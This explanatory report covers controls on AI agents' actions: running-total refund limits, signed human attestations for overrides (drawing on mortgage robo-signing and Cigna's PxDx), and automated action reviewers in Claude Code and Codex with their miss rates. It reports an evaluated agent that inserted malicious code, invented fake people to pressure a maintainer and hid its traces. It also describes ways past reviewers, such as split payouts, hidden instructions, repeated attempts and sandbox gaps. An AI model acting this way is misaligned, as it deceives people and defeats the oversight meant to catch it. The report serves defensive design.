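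Suppose another customer is due $900 and the agent proposes two refunds of $450. Each would pass a per-refund limit, but the limit here applies to the running total, so the second refund needs review.

| Proposed payout | Unreviewed total, including this one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $450 refund | $450 | Paid automatically |
| Another $450 refund | $900 | Held, then approved by the supervisor |
| $60 in store credit a week later | $510 | Held |
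| $40 in store credit instead | $490 | Paid automatically |

The first $450 has already been paid out by the time the gate holds anything. The limit doesn't prevent every split, but it caps what one customer can receive without review at $500 in 30 days. The program counts pending payouts as well as finished ones so that two requests arriving together can't both be checked against a total of zero. It leaves out payouts that a person has approved, because otherwise every small refund after the $740 one would need a review too.

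Tallam's design instead sends every action that pays out value to a person, whatever the amount, so splitting a refund does not avoid review. This rule is stricter, but the supervisor would have to review all 400 refunds each day, which would take nearly four hours. With the running total, if 5% of the 360 small refunds pushed a customer over the limit, the supervisor would review 18 more requests a day, adding about ten minutes of work.

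A limit per customer won't catch a pattern spread across many customers, so the retailer still needs the cap on its daily total. The finance director should also set the new limit, because the policy requires approval for refunds above $500, and counting two smaller refunds as one changes what that policy means.

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, call limits of this kind aggregation bounds. They name them as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorising agents, along with enforcement while the agent is running. Limits on money are easy to set because amounts can be added up. It is much harder to say how many harmless facts an agent may send out before they amount to a confidential report.

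Tallam's rule for information depends on the order of events. Once an agent reads a confidential file, it loses permission to send anything outside for the rest of the session. This would stop an agent from reading a confidential report and then emailing a summary to an outsider, even though the agent is allowed to do each separately. But it would also stop the agent from sending an unrelated email to a supplier later in the session. The restriction ends with the session, so an agent that keeps notes between sessions needs a rule that carries over from one session to the next.

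### What researchers have tested

Many of the parts, including digital signatures, expiry times and single-use numbers, are old and well understood. There is less evidence for the newer claim that together they can control a capable agent without making it useless.

Tallam built the part of the system that makes decisions and tested it with simulated agents. It computed the correct permissions for all 5,000 random delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the delegator held. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that the rules are enough when a real agent is connected to real email and payment systems. Tallam says this evaluation remains to be done.

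Tallam also replayed some of the paper's example threats through the software. The reported cases include an agent that read confidential data and then sent an outside message, and one that exceeded its delegated permissions, but not the calendar invitation. Tying approval to effects may be the most useful idea in the paper, but so far it is supported by argument rather than experiment.

He and Yu tested more of the steps between proposal and action. They ran 500 proposed changes through a prototype five times each, on a single workstation with simulated cloud services. Three engineers had independently labelled each change with the decision and level of review it should receive.

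| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a policy check alone | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median time with three automated validators | 185 milliseconds |
| Median time for the broker's final check | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Agreement with the engineers on the level of review | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with reviewing everything | 68.2% |

The error rates matter more than the speed. Agreement of 96.8% means the software misrouted about 16 of the 500 changes. He and Yu don't break these down, so some may have received too much review and others too little. If the 0.4% is a share of all 2,500 attempts, the prototype admitted ten unsafe changes, which could be the same two changes in each of the five runs. That rate is low for routine work, but it would be hard to accept without another safeguard for changes that could expose a company's private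 data. The results also don't include a live agent trying to get its work done despite the gate.

There is better evidence for a related design called CaMeL, which tracks where an agent's data came from and uses permissions to stop that data from flowing to the wrong place. Tallam reports that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel work, compared with 84% without the protection. Strict control over an agent's actions can therefore make it somewhat less useful without making it useless. However, CaMeL protects a single agent from hidden instructions, and this result doesn't measure how well people review what reaches them.

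Other proposals are further from being tested this way. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) argue for one policy layer across all of a company's agents. The layer answers each request with a yes or no and can attach duties, such as obtaining a person's approval or writing an audit record. They also propose a method for evaluating such systems. All five authors work for SuperAgentX AI, so an independent trial would carry more weight than their own. The UT Austin slides are teaching material and aren't presented as a description of a deployed system.

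### Delay

The software adds very little delay. Even with three validators, He and Yu's checks usually finish in under half a second, and an agent's own steps often take longer. Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the supervisor, who needs about 22 minutes a day to judge 40 large refunds but may not get to a request that arrives at 18:00 until the next morning.

An organisation can shorten this wait without weakening the review by appointing a deputy with the same authority and letting the agent work on other refunds in the meantime. The 15-minute expiry should start when the supervisor approves the request, not when the agent submits it, or most requests would expire in the queue. However, a short expiry can force the supervisor to repeat work. If the payment system is down for an hour, approvals given in the first 45 minutes expire before it returns.

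False alarms also cause delay and add to approval fatigue. Tallam proposes measuring how often a gate blocks actions it should have allowed, and keeping the share of actions sent to people within a target range. The paper leaves open how to present those actions so that people judge them properly.

### Incomplete lists of effects

Tying approval to effects avoids having to list every forbidden action, but it works only if someone has labelled every tool's effects correctly. If nobody has noted that a calendar invitation can send information to outsiders, the invitation goes out without review, just as it would under a rule that covers only email.

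Labelling what each tool can do is hard to automate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a language model listed the types of action that 100 unfamiliar tools could take, based on their descriptions. Its full list matched the one human labellers had agreed on for 69% of the tools, and it identified the main action for 90%. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or risky, so the model might do better on an ordinary set. But the human labellers also worked from the descriptions alone, which can be incomplete or misleading, so even matching labels may be wrong.

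The effect can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. Inviting three colleagues to a meeting sends nothing outside the company, while adding one client does. The model in that study labeled tools only by what they can do in general, not by the details of a particular call. A company that relied on those labels would have to hold every invitation for review or let every one through. It is better to check the guest list at the review step, although someone has to write such a check for each tool whose effect depends on how it is used.

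Labelling effects is still better than naming forbidden actions, because the refund gate sends any tool without a label to a person for review. A rule that names forbidden actions would allow the same tool until someone thought to forbid it. The extra reviews are annoying for a week or so after the retailer adds a tool, which gives someone a reason to write the label.

### Emergencies

Refusing by default can be unsafe. Suppose criminals are using stolen accounts to collect refunds at 3 a.m., and the agent proposes to suspend all payouts. If the suspension needs approval and nobody is awake to give it, the theft continues. An outage can cause the same problem. When He and Yu's broker can't reach the revocation service, it refuses high-stakes changes, which might include the one that would restore the service.

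An organisation can settle some of these cases in advance. The retailer could let the agent suspend payouts without approval, because a suspension is easy to reverse, but require a person to restart them. For each protected action, the organisation has to ask what happens if the action stays blocked for eight hours. A delayed refund makes a customer wait, but delaying a firewall change that would stop an intruder may do much more damage than approving a change by mistake.

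Other emergencies will need a way past the normal rules, but people may use it whenever the gate is slow. He and Yu argue that emergency actions should still go through the gate, with narrower permissions, certificates that expire sooner and a mandatory replay of the decisions afterwards. Even so, they list emergency access among the main ways an attacker or a hurried employee could defeat the system. UT Austin likewise asks for stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a later review, so that using the exception requires more of a person than getting an ordinary approval.

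The gate itself is also a target, because whoever controls the signing key or the list of effects can approve anything. Tallam accepts that losing control of the central decision system would be catastrophic. Changes to the gate therefore need at least as much protection as the actions it controls. At the retailer, a developer who wants to raise the $500 limit for a weekend test should have to submit the change, with an end date, to the finance director for approval.

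## Named human attestation before an override

Sometimes a gate blocks an action that should go ahead. Suppose the retailer gives customers 30 days to return a product, and a $740 camera reaches the warehouse on day 44. The refund agent proposes a refund and the gate blocks it. But the customer posted the camera on time and the courier mislaid it for two weeks, so a manager decides to pay anyway.

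That decision is an override, which lets an action proceed although a rule or check has stopped it. It differs from the supervisor's ordinary approval of a large refund, where the policy requires a person to decide and either answer complies with it. In an override, the manager sets aside a policy that has already ruled out the refund. If the refund turns out to be a mistake, the manager has to explain why the company paid, because the policy didn't allow it.

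Some designs require a named attestation before an override. The attestation is a recorded statement by an identified, authenticated person that they reviewed the specific action and accept responsibility for it.

### A click, a log entry and a signature

A click on "approve" resembles an attestation but proves less. It shows only that a person or program pressed the button while the manager's account was logged in. That could have been a colleague at an unlocked computer, or an agent controlling the manager's browser.

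Software writes log entries automatically. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which each entry records the caller, the permission used, digests of the input and output, the policy version and the result. These entries help reconstruct events, but no person has attested to anything in them. The paper also assumes that human approvals are genuine.

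A cryptographic signature shows which private key signed this exact content. He and Yu claim that tying signatures to one action and its evidence prevents "generic rubberstamping". Tying them this way does stop anyone from reusing an approval, but a manager can still sign without reading.

An attestation adds a claim about what the person did. The claim may be false, but it makes excuses harder. A manager who only clicked a button can say afterwards that they took it to mean "seen", which is hard to say after signing "I have read the evidence below and accept responsibility for this refund".

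### What the record should hold

For the late camera, the record might look like this. The names and details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated person | Maria Keller, customer service manager, signed in with a hardware key |
| Exact action | Refund $740 on order 20418 to the card that paid for it |
| Rule overridden | Returned goods must arrive within 30 days of delivery |
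| Evidence shown | Delivery on 3 June, courier's receipt of 1 July, warehouse scan of 17 July |
| Reason | The customer posted the camera on day 28 and the courier caused the delay |
| Time | Evidence opened 18 July at 14:16, signed at 14:22 |
| Scope | This refund only, and the review of refunds above $500 still applies |
| Expiry | 19 July at 17:00, if the refund has not gone out |
| Statement | "I have read the evidence listed and accept responsibility for this override" |

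Before accepting the record, the gate checks that the finance director has authorized Keller to waive the return deadline. Keller's signature waives only that deadline. The supervisor still has to review the refund because it is above $500. If Keller had started the request herself, someone else would have to sign.

Naming the overridden rule in each attestation lets the company count how often managers waive it. If they waive the deadline 30 times a month because of the same courier, the finance director should probably change the deadline or the courier. Stating the override's scope matters because the agent may otherwise treat one exception as a precedent, as it did with the loyal customer's late return.

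The evidence field is the easiest to get wrong. He and Yu's approval screen shows operators a summary of the evidence, but the signature covers a digest of all of it, so an operator could sign for a document that never appeared on the screen. The record should keep a copy of what the signer saw, including any summary that a model wrote, so that an investigator can tell whether the signer was careless or misled.

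Ideally, the evidence also comes from somewhere other than the agent. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) argues that approvers need "independent context, not the agent's own account". If the refund agent writes that the courier was late, Keller can't check the claim unless she also sees something like the courier's own receipt.

The reviewer should write the reason for the override herself. If the agent drafts it, the record will always contain a plausible reason, whether or not she thought about the refund. Requiring her to write it doesn't guarantee thought either, since people can paste "customer goodwill" into every record. But a reason that has to cite a particular fact from the evidence is harder to write without looking at the evidence.

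### What a name can and can't secure

People often assume that putting a name on a decision makes someone accountable for it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The signer can be identified.
2. The signer had the means to judge the action, including time, information and relevant knowledge.
3. The signer was free to refuse.
4. The signer faces consequences for signing carelessly.

If all four premises hold, it is fair to hold Keller responsible for a bad override, and she has a reason to be careful. But her name in the record supports only the first premise. It doesn't show that she understood the refund, that she could have said no, or that anyone will look at the record again. In the mortgage and insurance cases below, companies collected huge numbers of names without the other three premises being true. Even the first premise needs more than a name, because the name may not belong to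 a real person.

### Invented people who wanted an approval

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project by making up people to support it. The agent was supposed to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, as part of a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent instead submitted a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub.

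A human maintainer had to approve the change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer that the submission would install malware. The agent then used a separate fake account to try to discredit the student.

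AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance.

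The agent used fake people to influence a real approver rather than forging an approval. But if a project accepted any change that two accounts had endorsed, an agent with several accounts could have supplied both endorsements. A two-person rule, such as the one in the EU AI Act for matching faces, offers little protection unless someone has verified that the approvals come from two different people.

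At the retailer, the company should check a manager's identity before issuing a signing key, and the gate should accept an attestation only from someone on its list of entitled managers. A display name, an email address or a message saying "Maria has approved this" should never be enough.

Authentication would not have solved the whole problem for the maintainer, a real person with genuine authority who came under pressure from invented people. The same could happen to Keller if the agent forwarded a supportive message from an invented colleague. So the gate should also show her which statements in the evidence come from verified people and which from unknown accounts.

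### A working model from drug regulation

Drug companies in the United States have had to deal with electronic names for almost three decades. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997, sets out when the Food and Drug Administration will accept an electronic signature in place of a handwritten one. A company might use one on the record of a batch of medicine, for example. Several of its requirements would suit an override almost unchanged:

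- The company must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, and can never reassign that signature to anyone else.
- The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.
- The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record by ordinary means.
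- A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password.
- Written policies must hold people responsible for whatever they do under their signatures.

Requiring each signature to state its meaning prevents a common confusion about what each signer did. If three people sign a refund record, an investigator needs to know who proposed the refund, who checked the evidence and who authorised the exception. If the record doesn't show this, each of them can say that their signature only meant they had seen it.

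Part 11 also requires companies to manage signatures so that using someone else's signature takes at least two people working together. An agent with access to its user's saved passwords could break this requirement by signing on its own, unless signing also requires something like a hardware key that the manager has to touch.

The rules do less to ensure that the signer has read anything. Someone who signs several records in one continuous session needs both components only for the first, and can sign the rest with just one, such as the password. That is reasonable for authentication, since the person has not left the keyboard, but it means that Keller could sign 40 overrides by typing her password 40 times, and every signature would comply. Part 11 also doesn't require a reason or a copy of the evidence the signer saw. It is a good model for the top and bottom of the override record, but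 the company has to design the middle itself.

### 400 affidavits a day

American mortgage lenders produced a vast number of authentic signatures with little or no review behind them. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to take a borrower's home. Usually an employee signed an affidavit swearing that the borrower was behind on payments and owed a certain amount. Courts routinely decided these cases from the documents without a trial, so a judge's decision could depend on whether the employee had checked those claims.

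Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated that he received about 400 documents a day and signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month. When a lawyer reminded him of his earlier figure of 10,000 a month, he said it might have been that many. At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he had an average of 72 seconds for each.

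Outside lawyers supplied the figures. Stephan's staff printed the documents, filled in blanks and stamped his name and title on them, but did not check the contents. Stephan kept no log of what he signed and did not remember signing the affidavit in the Maine case. He knew judges relied on his affidavits, but did not know how his company made sure the payment data in its system was accurate.

Stephan may have checked some of what he signed, despite the nickname "robo-signer". He testified in a Maine deposition that he reviewed each affidavit against the company's loan system before signing. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), drew on this deposition and an earlier one in Florida, and concluded that he routinely signed without the supporting documents and without verifying the information. The two accounts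 may be partly compatible, because 72 seconds is enough to compare a number with a screen but hardly enough to establish that the number is right.

Stephan's case was one of many. HUD OIG reviewed the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages and found that signers at all five routinely claimed personal knowledge they did not have. Signers often lacked the means to judge what they were signing. At Wells Fargo, people signed hundreds of affidavits a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Some held the title "vice president of loan documentation", but their only duty in that role was to sign. In a separate review of 21 sampled Wells Fargo loans, HUD OIG (2012) found affidavits signed without verification in all 21.

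Other signers lacked basic knowledge of what they were signing. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts* describes depositions in which some signers could not define "affidavit" and others barely knew what a mortgage was. The depositions are sworn testimony, but a lawyer defending 3,000 homeowners gathered them, so they may not be typical.

One Chase employee described silent reliance when she testified that she had no personal knowledge of the contents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica. If her staff were like Stephan's, they had not checked the contents either.

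It was also doubtful whether employees were free to refuse. Two Bank of America employees testified that management told them to carry on after they raised concerns about how the bank notarised documents. One of the managers said she did not recall this. A notary there said the bank judged him against a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, which left 45 to 48 seconds for each.

The notaries were supposed to safeguard the first premise by confirming the signer's identity. But notaries at three of the servicers routinely stamped documents without seeing anyone sign. Some at Wells Fargo let other people use their stamps. So even though a second named person had a legal duty to authenticate the first, that person's signature often verified nothing.

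GMAC apologised for what it called a procedural error. In the statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said it believed the contents of the affidavits were accurate and that its review had found no factual misstatements. That may be true, and many of the borrowers probably were behind on their payments. But the signatures were supposed to show that the contents were accurate, and they could not.

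Some of the figures the inspector general could test were wrong. Chase could document the amounts in only four of 36 affidavits, partly because its software had overwritten the account histories, and three of those four were wrong. Seven Bank of America affidavits contained interest errors of $16 to $470. These samples are too small to give an error rate, and they provide no evidence about GMAC's affidavits.

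The companies bore the main financial consequences. In 2012 the five servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Under its terms, signers must be trained and must base affidavits on their own review of reliable evidence, and the servicers may not pay people by volume in ways that encourage haste. These terms help signers judge what they are signing and reduce the pressure to sign, which requiring a signature alone doesn't do.

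### 1.2 seconds a claim

Mortgage signers often had little training, but the people who signed denials at the health insurer Cigna were doctors employed for their medical judgment. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

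In Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system, software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers that care necessary. Cigna pays if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors. Former employees said these doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

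Patients received letters, signed by real, licensed doctors, saying that their treatment was "not medically necessary". One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds per claim.

One of those patients, himself a physician, had taken a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

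Cigna's own forecast is further evidence that the doctors' signatures made little difference to the outcome. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. If Cigna expected doctors to judge each case, it could predict that number from the list alone only by assuming that they would nearly always agree with the software.

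Few mistakes came back to the person who had signed the denial. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reported that, after the report, the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna that about 80% of certain denials of treatment needing advance approval, which go through another process, were overturned. She suggested that PxDx might be making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. The 80% figure doesn't show how many PxDx denials were wrong, because it covers a different kind of decision.

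Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In July Cigna Healthcare (2023) published a longer defence, saying that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays 94% of claims automatically. Cigna says that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. It also says that PxDx only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence, that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, and that they do review claims whose codes don't match.

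Much of this is compatible with the report. If PxDx pays 94% of claims, 300,000 denials would mean about five million claims, which is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Settling cheap claims by comparing codes may also be sensible, since reviewing one by hand can cost a few hundred dollars. Reviewing each of the 300,000 denials for even one minute would have taken about 15 doctors working full time.

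These points are a defense of the sorting software, but they don't show what a doctor added by signing in 1.2 seconds. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It could have told patients that software had rejected the code and how to correct it. Instead, it sent them a doctor's finding about medical necessity, claiming a review that, according to its own documents and former staff, hardly took place.

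### What state laws now require

Many states already required a doctor's review before an insurer denied a claim on medical grounds. California's rules called for a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that rubber-stamping the software's output would make it hard to comply with state law. Newer laws describe the review in more detail.

Since January 2025, a California law known as SB 1120 has barred insurers from using software to deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue must make the decision, considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer is unlikely to avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes.

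Arizona followed with a law, effective July 2026, that requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This comes close to banning both bulk acceptance and silent reliance on a recommendation.

Neither law sets a minimum time for a review, so a doctor could open each file for three seconds and claim to have used independent judgment. To check that claim, a regulator would need records such as when the doctor opened the file and what they wrote about it. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law governs those plans.

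### Does accountability make people check?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known experiment on this. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They could make errors of omission, by missing a problem because the aid had not reported it, or errors of commission, by following the aid when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

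That supports the idea behind attestation, but in a study of professional pilots two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. It may also be that careful people both feel accountable and check more, in which case the feeling doesn't cause the checking.

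A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, helps explain why results vary. Accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know what answer their audience wants, because people who know tend to give that answer. Finally, it helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask how they decided.

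Keller should therefore know before she opens the request that someone may ask her to explain her decision, and that person should care whether she got it right. Bank of America's notaries had an hourly target and Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards of the cases they had handled, so both groups were accountable in a sense. But those measures tracked volume, which people can increase fastest by not reading the documents.

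None of this research tested people who sign for an AI agent's actions, and direct replications of the 2000 experiment seem to be scarce. A well-designed attestation probably makes some people more careful, but it is unknown how much more careful, or whether the effect lasts after many signatures.

### When the signer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that blaming the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her argument is a reason to distrust named attestation even if it works as intended.

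A company could use attestations to create such a person deliberately. Suppose the retailer installs an agent that misreads courier receipts, and the retailer also gives Keller 200 overrides a day and requires her to sign each one. When the losses come to light, the company has 200 signed statements for each day saying that she accepted responsibility, and none from the people who chose the agent and set her workload. Stephan was in a similar position. His name became the symbol of the scandal, although he had not designed the process and the inspector general attributed the failures to the servicers' controls.

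Signers need enough time, adequate information and real power to refuse, but the organisation will be tempted to assume these conditions rather than provide them. Amazon reportedly planned to have senior engineers sign for their colleagues' AI-assisted changes, though it has denied requiring this. Engineers under such a rule would need fewer other duties, or they would soon be signing changes without reading them.

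One way to keep the organisation honest is to record the conditions under which each person signs. Alongside Keller's name, the record could show how many overrides she handled that day, how long the evidence was open, and who set her workload. An investigator who finds 200 signatures in a day would then know to question whoever set the workload first. The mortgage affidavits and Cigna's letters left this information out, and lawyers and reporters had to uncover it.

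Attestation also makes people more cautious only about the decision they have to sign. Keller's name goes on every refund she approves but not on her refusals, so she is safest refusing everything. The customer with the mislaid camera then loses $740 because a manager didn't want to sign. Recording who refused, and why, would reduce this problem. At Cigna, doctors signed the refusals and paying a claim needed no doctor, so the pressure there depended on what the company measured.

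These drawbacks are a reason to use attestation sparingly. A manager who signs three overrides a week can spend ten minutes on each and will probably remember them. If the retailer needs dozens a day, its rules are badly designed, and it should change them instead of hiring more signers.

The signer's power to refuse also needs protection from people above them. If Keller rejects an override and her boss wants it to go ahead, the boss shouldn't be able to keep sending it back until she gives in. If the boss has authority over the return policy, they can sign the override personally, with Keller's refusal attached; otherwise, they have to ask the finance director.

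## When a model does the approving

A coding agent may propose hundreds of commands in an afternoon, too many for anyone to review as closely as a manager can review a few overrides a week. Vendors increasingly pass these decisions to an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

The best-documented example is auto mode, now the usual starting mode in Claude Code. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, unattended runs of Claude Code still start in manual mode, which refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. Manual mode is also the starting mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law.

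### Allow rules, a fast filter and a slower check

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, except for the broadest allow rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without further checks, on the grounds that a developer can inspect and undo the edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services generally go to the classifier, which by default is another model, Claude Sonnet 5.

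Anthropic described the classifier in March 2026 as working in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the filter allows it. If the filter flags it, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This second check clears most of the filter's false alarms, and it adds little cost or delay because few actions need it.

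The classifier is instructed to look for a matching block rule, then for an exception, and then for evidence that the user authorised the action. The default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, releasing software to live systems and overwriting a shared project's history. The classifier has to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents.

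### Why the agent's explanations are left out

The classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages because they could persuade the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, for example by falsely claiming that "the user implicitly approved this earlier."

Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, since a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

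With this setup, if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. When Anthropic tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

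Anthropic has since given the classifier some context that the agent doesn't write: the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard work, a report on whether the project has unsaved changes.

### What happens after repeated blocks

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns that it was blocked and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

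The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Suppose it misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests, and an agent makes ten dangerous attempts. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one attempt got through would be

1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

Real attempts at the same task resemble each other, so the errors are not independent and the true figure is probably lower. It would still be higher than for one attempt.

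In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent still doesn't take the blocked action, but it keeps working. An organisation that relied on the earlier behaviour can therefore no longer count on the run ending at the limit, though each new attempt still goes through the usual checks.

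### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex checks fewer actions, because it depends more on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works under the same limits as before, and when it asks to cross one, a separate Codex agent answers in place of the user. In a May 2026 version of its documentation, OpenAI still listed the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as an option.

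Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It sees the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. This lets it check where a job number came from, but it also means a misleading file or a persuasive agent could mislead it.

After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

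*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the use of auto-review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

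We can learn little about safety from the 99% approval rate, because nobody reports how many of the 713 were dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues measured usability by how often the reviewer approved actions that users had approved. If a user had approved an action without reading it, the reviewer scored better by approving it too.

The researchers tested safety separately with synthetic cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by hidden instructions to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

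Auto-review can't stop a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent planting malicious code in a formatting tool installed within the project. Git often ignores the folder where the tool is installed, so the change may not show up in its list of changed files. The next time the user saves a file, their editor could run the code outside the sandbox. Claude Code's exemption for project edits may leave a similar gap, since it also relies on version control to make edits visible.

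### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version of auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

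The slower check makes auto mode much less annoying but also lets more dangerous actions through. How good a trade this is depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 harmless actions | About 40 | About 9,950 |
| 10 dangerous actions | About 8 | About 2 |

The fast filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and let through fewer than one dangerous action on average. Adding the slower check prevents about 809 of those false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That is acceptable if the action deletes a test file, but far too risky if it deletes the customer database.

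Only about one in six of the 48 blocks would be correct. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be correct. A block is therefore weak evidence that the agent was doing something dangerous. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms could account for most of Gusto's figure, depending on how many actions its sessions contained.

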